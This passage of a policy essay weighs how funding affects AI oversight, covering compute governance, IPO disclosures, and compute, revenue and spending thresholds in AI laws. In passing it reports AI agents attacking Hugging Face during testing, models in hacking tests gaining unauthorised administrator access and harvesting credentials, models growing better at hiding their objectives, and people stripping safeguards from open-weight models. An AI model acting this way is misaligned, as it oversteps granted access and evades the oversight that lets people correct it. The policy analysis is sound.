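Little research isolates the effect of venture funding on how far fintech companies get ahead of the rules. The economist Greg Buchak and colleagues came close in 2018 with a study of American mortgages. Non-bank lenders, including online ones, nearly doubled their market share between 2007 and 2015. The researchers attributed about 60 per cent of this growth to the heavier regulation of banks and about 30 per cent to better technology. Lending evidently moves to where the rules are lighter, but they did not test whether venture capital speeds this up.

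Regulatory sandboxes offer better evidence about funding. In a sandbox, a company tests a new product on a limited number of real customers for a limited time while the regulator watches. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first one in 2016, and more than 50 countries have copied it. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect by using the fact that British companies entered at different times. After entering, companies raised 15 per cent more capital and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. They were also more likely to survive. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found some benefits beyond the companies that took part.

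In these cases supervision attracted investment, probably because investors learned more about the companies and worried less about how regulators would treat them. A young company that wants funding may therefore have a reason to seek supervision early, which is the opposite of Uber's strategy.

Neither study measured whether sandboxes shorten the regulatory lag. Sandboxes could shorten it by letting a regulator notice and test a product before most of the public can buy it. But participation is voluntary, and someone in Bankman-Fried's position would have been unlikely to show a regulator the books. Sandboxes also appeal to British companies because many of them need permission to operate anyway. A Chinese P2P platform in 2013 needed no permission, so a supervised trial would only have delayed it.

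### Where the comparison with AI fails

Courts can count financial losses and sometimes make up for them. By the end of July 2026, most FTX customers were due to have received 105 per cent of their claims, according to Unchained's *FTX to Send Roughly $900 Million to Creditors in Fifth Distribution*. The claims use prices from November 2022, so a customer who had held one bitcoin, then worth about $16,000, would receive about $16,800, although bitcoin later traded above $100,000. Chinese savers fared much worse. Still, officials in both countries could say how much money was missing and return some of it, whereas they could not bring back people killed by a virus that someone had designed with an AI model's help.

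Bank capital rules also rely on long records of how often borrowers default. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so a regulator setting a risk weight for a frontier model would have to rely mostly on assumptions like Gan's. A large enough harm could also exceed any capital a developer could hold.

Inspectors would also learn less from access to an AI model than from access to a financial firm's books. An auditor who had compared FTX's records with its actual holdings could have found the missing billions. Even extensive access to an AI model may not be enough to assess it, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

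A licence required only for public release can also come too late for AI models, which can do damage before then. Libra could not harm the public while nobody could buy it, so regulators lost nothing by waiting until Facebook wanted to launch it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and a licence for public release would not have prevented that attack.

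## How high costs can make developers easier to oversee

Building a frontier model is so expensive that overseers may be able to step in long before its release. A developer needs tens of thousands of chips, buildings with enough electricity, and investors or lenders to pay for them. Securing each of these leaves evidence, and some require a permit. This is the best argument against the claim that capital helps developers outrun oversight. The argument depends on AI being expensive, and it is weaker when money is plentiful because more companies can afford to compete.

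### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, first set out this argument in detail. AI depends on data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, so governments struggle to control who has them. Compute comes from physical chips, which are easier to govern for four reasons:

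- Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so others can detect it.
- A supplier can refuse to sell chips to a particular buyer.
- Developers and cloud companies can measure and report computing power fairly easily.
- A handful of companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

Overseers could use these properties to see who is building powerful AI, influence what they build and when, and enforce rules. In the notation of the oversight gap, better visibility and enforcement make t_o earlier, while limiting a developer's chips makes t_c later.

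### Developers, data centres and chips

High costs keep the number of frontier developers small. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains how this helped regulators when developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Regulators could track chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up. They could also estimate how good the next model would be, because a model's error falls predictably as its data and compute increase. This let them prepare tests in advance and leave smaller companies alone.

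But even a small number of developers can be secretive about what they do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including data, safety practices and testing before release.

Large data centres are hard to hide, and their size limits what a developer can train in them:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × time

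An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. At that rate, a site with 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. An overseer watching the construction could work this out months before the site opens. From outside, though, nobody can tell whether the finished site is training a model, running experiments or serving customers.

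Building and connecting a data centre usually requires permits, and so would putting one in space. SpaceX, which owns xAI, wants to run AI computing on satellites and may launch as many as a million. The company warns in its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from 2026, that it may not get all the approvals it needs for launches, radio frequencies and debris control. US aviation regulators have already made it investigate several failed Starship test flights before flying the rocket again. These permits can delay computing capacity, but they exist to protect people from falling debris and radio interference. A regulator would probably exceed its powers if it refused one because of what an AI model could do.

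The supply of chips offers more direct control. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. Since 2022 the United States has used this concentration to keep advanced chips from Chinese buyers. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to go further:

- An international registry could record who owns each chip.
- Cloud companies could report customers that train very large models.
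- Limits on the connections between chips could make it harder to combine them into a large system.
- Chips could require permission from several parties before a risky training run starts.

Some of these measures still need fundamental research. Badly designed ones could expose private data or trade secrets, or give too much power to whoever controls the chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend exempting small-scale computing from such measures. They disagree among themselves about which ones would be desirable.

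Export controls show the strength and limits of this approach. According to the broadcaster DW, Chinese companies with restricted access to the best chips concentrated on "good enough" open models. One of them, Moonshot AI, presented its Kimi K3 model on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company still planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, so that other organisations could run the model on their own chips. A chip shortage can therefore limit how many customers a developer serves without preventing it from building a strong model, and may even encourage it to publish the weights.

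### Disclosure to investors, lenders and insurers

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a description of its main risks. It must then report its results every quarter, and investors can sue if it misleads them. SpaceX's first public filing appeared in May 2026, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A confidential filing goes to the securities regulator, and the public can read it only if the company goes ahead with the sale.

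Anthropic's prospectus contains information that safety overseers could use. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their tasks or had tried to evade oversight. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives.

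SpaceX told investors that AI laws in the EU, California and New York could "delay or halt deployment of new systems". It also acknowledged that less restrained versions of its Grok chatbot, including a "Spicy" image mode, could attract regulators' attention. Ireland's data protection authority had opened an inquiry into Grok in February.

Filings can also show who is buying compute. SpaceX's filing revealed Anthropic's contract for xAI's computing power, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That was about five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. An overseer could learn about such a deal without a special reporting rule for AI.

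However, the securities regulator, the SEC, does not inspect AI models. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states on its cover that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor confirmed that the prospectus is accurate. Important warnings can also get lost in such long documents. By Mills's count, Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Quarterly reports are also slow for a company that may release a new model every ten weeks.

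Auditors check a company's accounts, not its models' hacking ability. Even on financial matters, investors may get less information than they want. SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing did not discuss whether it should test xAI's assets for a loss of value after staff departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

Lenders look for threats to repayment. Some of Anthropic's computing agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and failing to meet some obligations could put the company in default on others. Its lenders may therefore hear early about a long safety delay, but they have a financial reason to oppose it.

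Insurers would have a better reason to inspect safety measures if they had to pay for an AI catastrophe. But Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover one.

Ordinary shareholders cannot do much either. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while trustees with no financial stake in the company can choose most of its board. This protects the company from shareholders who want it to slow down as well as those who want it to go faster.

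### Cheaper imitation

Even if overseers could watch every frontier developer, other companies would soon reach the same capabilities for much less money. They can use better algorithms, avoid the leaders' failed experiments, and train a model on another model's outputs (distillation).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, by Epoch's speculative estimate. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 with about one eleventh of the compute. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 20 points higher than the original GPT-4 with a fifth of its compute. Training compute figures leave out failed experiments and the resources used to build any model that others later distilled, so imitators' true savings are hard to measure.

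At the speed assumed above, 5,000 H100 chips could train Kimi K2.5 in about 34 days. They would need roughly 10 megawatts if they used as much power per chip as OpenAI's data centres did in 2023. Training GPT-5 would take slightly longer, even with ten times as many chips. An overseer looking only for giant data centres could easily miss the smaller training run.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones differ by several months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists measurements made at different times. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describe measurements by government evaluators. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The most recent figure, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from EconoTimes'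 *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| NIST | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Semafor, on UK tests | August 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
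| EconoTimes | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against one US model | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The lag may look shorter on public tests because developers can train their models on similar questions. It also varies by skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on a popular comparison of text answers while costing 40 per cent less. But Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a government assessment of hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

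A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on its hacking index, to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. People who download an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

If the oversight gap is shorter than the lag, overseers can act while only a few companies have the capability. If the gap is 12 months and the lag is between four and eight, people will have been able to download an equally capable model for four to eight months before overseers act. Soon after that, the size of a data centre may not matter, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

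Evaluators can move quickly enough to assess a model before its weights are released. The UK and US institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, six days after Moonshot presented the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. But neither government had authority over a Chinese company's release.

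High costs make the first appearance of a dangerous capability easier to notice. If overseers find it in a leading model, they have several months to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences before cheaper models catch up. They lose much of that time if they learn of it only when the developer releases the model.

### Capabilities that a data centre does not reveal

Caputo argues that training after pretraining and longer reasoning undermine rules that identify dangerous models by the size of their pretraining runs. A regulator that knew the size of the run could still underestimate what the finished model can do. To an outsider, the computing power a model uses to reason also looks much like ordinary customer traffic.

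Caputo expected this change to bring many more companies to the frontier. Open-weight developers have come close, but the best models of 2026 still come from a few very rich companies. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, so chips remain a good guide to which companies could be at the frontier, though a less reliable guide to what a company's next model will be able to do. Caputo recommends requiring more transparency from developers and monitoring their data, new methods and use of compute after training.

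Developers' internal use of models is even harder to see. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could introduce weaknesses into the company's systems or into the training of later models. Mills adds that AI agents could work too fast for human reviewers to keep up. The data centre would look the same from outside, so outsiders would depend on the developer or its employees to report the problem.

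Keeping a model internal also makes it harder to imitate, because other companies need access to a model to distil it. This gives overseers more time before the capability spreads, but only if the developer tells them about the model.

### If funding fell

A fall in funding would slow the purchase of new chips, but owners would keep using the chips they had already paid for as long as those chips earned more than their electricity and upkeep cost.

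Gan's racing model, in which research capacity doubles every 12 months and the takeoff period lasts 18, gives a rough idea of the effect. Measured in months of research at the starting pace, the total work is

(2^1.5 − 1) × 12 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 31.7

If funding stops after nine months, the developer will have done (2^0.75 − 1) × 12 ÷ ln 2, or about 11.8 months' worth of work, and will be working at 1.68 times its starting pace. If it keeps its chips but cannot add any, the remaining 19.9 months' worth takes another 11.8 months, so the whole period lasts 20.8 months instead of 18. If overseers keep to their original dates, the oversight gap narrows by less than three months.

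A developer short of cash might also move half of its research compute to paying customers, or lose half of its chips. In either case, it would finish after about 25.7 months, nearly eight months late. The effect therefore depends on whether the developer can keep its compute and afford to use it for research.

A downturn would hit some developers much harder than others. Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and it has since raised money from public shareholders. OpenAI, which was still making large losses, would have to cut back sooner. Anthropic is also vulnerable because its minimum payments would continue even if customers left, and it could lose access to data centres if it defaulted. Another developer could then rent those data centres.

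If weaker companies dropped out, overseers would have fewer developers to watch, and the race among those left might slow down. Evaluators could also get cheaper chips and hire researchers more easily, provided their own funding didn't fall. But governments might be reluctant to restrict an industry that was already shrinking.

Bankruptcies could also spread AI chips among more companies. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, new owners bought fibre-optic networks cheaply and kept using them. AI chips become outdated much faster than cables, but for a few years, companies that could not have afforded new ones might buy enough to train a capable model. Overseers could then have more developers to find, even though the industry as a whole would have less money.

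## Rules triggered by spending, revenue or compute

Frontier developers use large amounts of chips, electricity and money, which makes them easy to find and gives legislators something to measure. A law on frontier AI needs a trigger, the measurable condition that brings a developer under it. Without one, the law would apply even to a student training a small model on a laptop, and an agency with a few dozen specialists would have to supervise every developer. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the cost of training, the developer's revenue, or a combination of these.

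Spending, revenue and compute are all stand-ins for danger, which nobody can measure reliably before a model exists. Cost and compute tend to rise with capability, and regulators can estimate them early and check them from outside, as Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) note in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. If a law instead applied to any model that shows a dangerous capability, developers would have a reason not to look for such capabilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Researchers also disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and one purpose of regulation is to help settle that disagreement.

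### Thresholds in laws and proposals

The EU's AI Act uses training compute to determine which duties developers have. Developers of models trained with at least 10^23 FLOP have basic duties on documentation and copyright, and heavier duties on testing, risk, incidents and security begin at 10^25 FLOP, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's AI Office can also apply the heavier duties to a model below that threshold if it considers the model risky enough.

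California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a cost threshold of $100 million in computing power for a single model. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and replaced the cost threshold with one based on revenue. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that a frontier developer counts as large, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

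An early version of New York's RAISE Act resembled SB 1047. It also covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million, which CSIS thinks was a response to DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. The final version dropped the distillation provision and adopted California's figures for compute and revenue. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which has a similar structure but requires outside evaluation. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, uses spending thresholds instead of counting operations. It covers a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer spent over $100 million on computing for its models in the previous 12 months.

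In Congress, the discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) used a trigger that combined 10^26 operations with revenue. Its sponsors developed part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte. The bill adds a test of AI spending for larger developers. It would also stop states from imposing their own duties of the same kind, and its sponsors had SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in mind, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan. If the bill passed, the federal trigger would matter much more than the state ones.

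By early September, the House had referred the bill to two committees but taken no further action (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its own blueprint for a federal law. The law would cover only developers that met both a compute test and a spending test.

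| Rule | Status | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | In force | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the AI Office |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of compute for one model |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 FLOP; large developers also need revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
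| Michigan HB 4668 | Bill | More than $5 million of compute for one model and $100 million for all models in 12 months |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $50 million in the previous year; large developers need $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | More than 10^26 FLOP; large developers also need revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months; very large ones need $5 billion and $10 billion |
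| ARI blueprint | Proposal, August 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP and $100 million spent on training in the past year |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Illustration, 2025 | More than $1 billion of AI research and development last year, or planned for this year |

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, want the law to apply to large AI developers as companies. Like Caputo, they argue that training compute has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, almost certainly took far less than 10^26 operations to train, but it outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics because it reasoned before answering.

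GPT-5 was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so a rule that assessed each model separately against a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered it. A rule that applied to any company with a model above that threshold would still have covered OpenAI, because its earlier GPT-4.5 had passed 10^26, according to Epoch AI data that CSIS cites.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a powerful training method that a developer guarded poorly. An employee could sabotage the systems that check for danger. A developer could run hundreds of small models together on a task that none could manage alone. It could also combine a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons with a weaker model that has it.

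American regulators already supervise banks as companies, because a failure in a bank's own processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They approve drugs individually, since what a maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. Frontier developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models after release and use them internally.

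Regulating the company also avoids a legal argument about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and connect them to other software. Under a rule for companies, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and separately before any decision that carried a large risk.

SB 53 uses a model's compute to identify which developers it covers, but some of its duties apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this mix as a sensible intermediate step, although the problems of counting compute remain.

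### Lean developers, rich developers and fixed sums

A developer that spends little can still build something dangerous. This was part of Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, and the evidence for it has grown since. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below even the EU's threshold for heavier duties.

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large companies would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may own or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They would rather spend heavily on protecting critical infrastructure. They still want rules for the largest developers, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first. Cheaper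 models take several months to catch up, which supports this approach if overseers use the time.

A spending trigger can also cover a rich company whose models are harmless. This seems less serious, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford to publish a safety plan. The larger burden is on the regulator, whose few specialists would spend time on that company. Ball and Ramakrishnan reduce the problem by counting only spending on general-purpose models, so a bank could spend any amount on detecting fraud without becoming a frontier developer.

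Fixed thresholds go out of date in several ways, one of which is that computing gets cheaper. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If computing power per dollar improves by 30 per cent a year, the same run costs $107 million after one year and $82 million after two.

As compute gets cheaper, a threshold of 10^26 operations therefore covers less expensive projects, while a threshold of $100 million allows more computing before it applies. California's legislators added the cost test to SB 1047 because they expected compute to become cheaper. Under a law that requires both, the compute threshold would be harder to reach in the first year of this example, and the cost threshold would be harder to reach by the third.

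The 10^26 threshold is already low for the leading companies. If OpenAI had used all its computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, for one training run, it would have passed the threshold in less than two days. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 by 2030. Even current counts are uncertain. It reports that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025, while CSIS counts about 18 in May 2026, though both rely on Epoch AI.

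Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need fewer changes, because companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do. That is plausible for the list of leading companies but not for their budgets. A smaller developer that spent $125 million in 2025 and quadrupled its spending every year, as Anthropic has roughly done with compute, would spend $2 billion in 2027, passing Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold without getting any closer to Anthropic.

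The laws and proposals handle outdated thresholds differently. The EU's AI Office can change its threshold. ARI wants the regulator to review the compute figure on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. The Great American AI Act draft only calls for yearly recommendations to Congress, and its transparency rules would expire after three years.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let developers build the same capability with less compute. The bill's sponsors seem to have cared more about keeping the number of regulated companies small than about continuing to cover dangerous capabilities as they require less compute.

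### Three invented companies

Suppose all the rules in the table are in force, and three companies do business in every place they cover.

- A start-up has raised $5 billion and has no revenue. It plans to spend $1.5 billion on AI research and development in 2027. From July to December it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which cost about $280 million, and it spends the rest on staff, data and equipment. The model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking. The start-up begins selling access in January 2028 and takes in $75 million a month.
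- A cloud company has $200 billion in yearly revenue and builds data centres mainly for other people's models. It also spends $2 billion a year developing general-purpose models for customer service, including $300 million on compute. The largest of these takes 5 × 10^24 operations and costs about $7 million.
- A low-cost laboratory has $30 million in yearly revenue and spends $200 million a year on research, of which $120 million goes on compute. In June 2028 it finishes a model as good at hacking as the start-up's. The final training run took 6 × 10^24 operations and cost about $8 million.

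| Rule | Start-up | Cloud company | Low-cost laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, heavier duties | By July 2027 | No | Only if designated |
| SB 1047 | July 2027 | No | No |
| SB 53, basic duties | July 2027 | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers | January 2029 | No | No |
| Michigan HB 4668 | September 2027 | Already covered | Before its model is finished |
| Great American AI Act | January 2029 | No | No |
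| FRONTIER Act, basic duties | July 2027 | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | February 2028 | No | No |
| ARI blueprint | September 2027 | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | January 2027 | Already covered | No |

The dates when the rules first apply to the start-up span two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger applies almost a year before the dangerous capability appears, because it counts planned spending. Most of the compute rules apply when training starts, about six months before the capability appears. ARI's blueprint applies two months later than those rules, because the start-up must first spend $100 million on training.

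The revenue tests take effect too late. The start-up has its first sales in 2028, so California and New York treat it as large only in 2029, a year after its model became dangerous. SB 53 would require it to report serious incidents from July 2027, but only large developers must send summaries of internal risks, so California would not receive them in the year California most needed them. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the start-up would not even count as a frontier developer until 2029.

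The FRONTIER Act does better because it tests revenue every month. The start-up would qualify as a large developer on 1 February 2028 and would have 90 days to publish its safety framework. But if it kept its model internal and sold nothing, it could spend all $5 billion without ever qualifying as a large developer. Investors can support a company in this position for years when financing is abundant, so revenue is a particularly bad trigger for rules meant to keep developers from outrunning oversight.

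The low-cost laboratory falls outside almost every rule. Michigan's bill covers it, but also covers the cloud company's customer-service models. Any threshold low enough to include the laboratory will probably cover many harmless companies too, unless the regulator can choose among them. The EU can, but only by designating a model after somebody has noticed what that model can do.

### Counting costs and compute

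These dates hold only if everyone agrees on the numbers, and a developer near a threshold would have a reason to count as little as possible. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but this left out the cost of R1, the model V3 had learned from. Casper and colleagues use the case to show how an accurate figure for one part of a project can make the whole project look cheap.

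Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^25 operations on its final training run. It also used 2 × 10^25 on failed runs and abandoned versions, 3 × 10^25 on generating training data, and 4 × 10^25 on a larger model that taught the final one. The final run is below the 10^26 threshold, but the whole project used 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

Casper and colleagues would count the whole project. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies, for leaving out repeated work and abandoned versions. Even with a full count, it can be unclear what to include, because a company may use the same basic research in several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if an AI system invents a better method and the developer uses it to train a small model, it is hard to say how much of the first system's compute should count towards the small model.

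Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude two main things from the count. The first is models and data that others had published for free, since anybody can use them and their true cost is often unknown. Regulators might still count anything the developer itself had released in the previous six months or so, because otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then exclude the work already done on it. The second is work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security threats, if the developer could justify this to an auditor.

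By contrast, the FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation towards its thresholds. A developer that spent $900 million on other AI work over three years would stay below the $1 billion threshold if it spent another $50 million on security and evaluation, but would cross it if it spent another $150 million. This gives a company near the threshold a small reason to spend less on safety. However, counting all AI spending also stops developers from avoiding the threshold by relabelling ordinary research as safety work.

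A company could also stay below a threshold by dividing its work among subsidiaries. If it spent $1.2 billion through three subsidiaries, at $400 million each, none would reach Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion. SB 53 and both federal texts therefore add affiliates' revenue together, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for spending. But the federal texts define an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary", so a lawyer might argue that a directly owned subsidiary does not count. The drafters probably did not intend this and could fix it with a few words.

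Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried that developers will split into separate companies to avoid these rules. Courts and bank regulators already know how to look past artificial divisions, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt would be obvious. Partnerships between independent companies are harder to deal with, because neither controls the other. Casper and colleagues suggest treating formal partners as one developer when they build a model together.

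Spending can also look low when a developer pays less than the usual price. A cloud company might supply $200 million of computing for $90 million because it owns shares in the developer. If the regulator counted only what the developer paid, the training run would fall below a $100 million threshold. Casper and colleagues accept estimates based on the market value of compute, and a law that required such estimates would solve this problem. They also want developers to submit itemised accounts that explain every estimate and exclusion.

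A cost threshold can miss activity that a compute threshold catches, and vice versa. Paying people to write training data costs a lot but uses no compute, while having a model write it uses a lot of compute but costs less. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend triggering a rule when a developer passes either threshold. SB 1047 and ARI's blueprint require both, which exempts more small companies but makes the rule easier to avoid, because a developer only has to stay below one threshold.

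### When a trigger takes effect

A trigger can help keep the oversight gap short only if it applies early enough for overseers to prepare. Of the triggers in the example, planned spending gives the earliest warning, but a regulator would have to know the plan. It could ask developers for their budgets and check these against their fundraising, chip orders and leases. Capital raised would give an even earlier warning, since the start-up raised $5 billion before it spent any of it, but none of the rules in the table uses this as a trigger.

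A rule that takes effect when training begins gives overseers less warning, and a developer can also improve an existing model without a new training run. A rule tied to each new model may not cover those improvements, but overseers can ask about them at any time if the rule applies to the company instead.

In the example, the EU would learn of the start-up's model by July 2027, but somebody would still have to test it and decide what to do. If this took nine months, the EU could act in April 2028, about four months after the capability appeared. If the EU relied instead on a revenue test that first applied in January 2029, the same decision would come in October 2029, 22 months after the capability appeared.

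The timing of the trigger hardly matters any more for OpenAI, Anthropic and the other established leaders. They almost certainly meet every condition in the table except the highest tier of the FRONTIER Act, which some of them may also meet. A better trigger would not shorten the gap for their next models, because the rules would already apply. The timing does matter for newcomers, and easy financing allows more of them to reach the frontier before they have any revenue.

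## Safety obligations that grow with a developer's capital

A capital-linked obligation is a safety duty that grows with a developer's spending, revenue or capital. Most current duties consist of plans and reports, and a safety plan costs about as much to write for a company that spends $1 billion a year as for one that spends $100 billion. A capital-linked obligation narrows the oversight gap if it slows developers or helps overseers act sooner. It might do neither, and just add costs that only rich developers can absorb.

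### A fixed share of research spending

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. The money would fund research such as studying how models work inside, keeping them predictable in new situations and testing them for dangerous capabilities. Better tests would help evaluators directly, but much of the other research could make models safer without helping outsiders assess them any sooner.

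Such a rule slows developers least when they can easily raise money. Suppose a developer spends $9.5 billion a year on capability research and $0.5 billion on safety. If it can't raise more, a one-third rule cuts its capability spending to $6.7 billion. In Gan's racing model, the same percentage cut in research compute lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 20. But if investors provide another $4.25 billion, the developer can spend $4.75 billion on safety, keep its capability spending at $9.5 billion and stay on its original schedule. Racing developers may even speed up in response to the rule, as Gan found for a mandatory share of compute.

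In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much compute. The pledge was also for a fixed amount, which would not grow with the company. A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 was little more than 1 per cent of what it had two years later.

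A legal duty would be harder to abandon, but someone would have to decide what counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. A developer could therefore meet its quota mostly by relabelling work it already planned to do.

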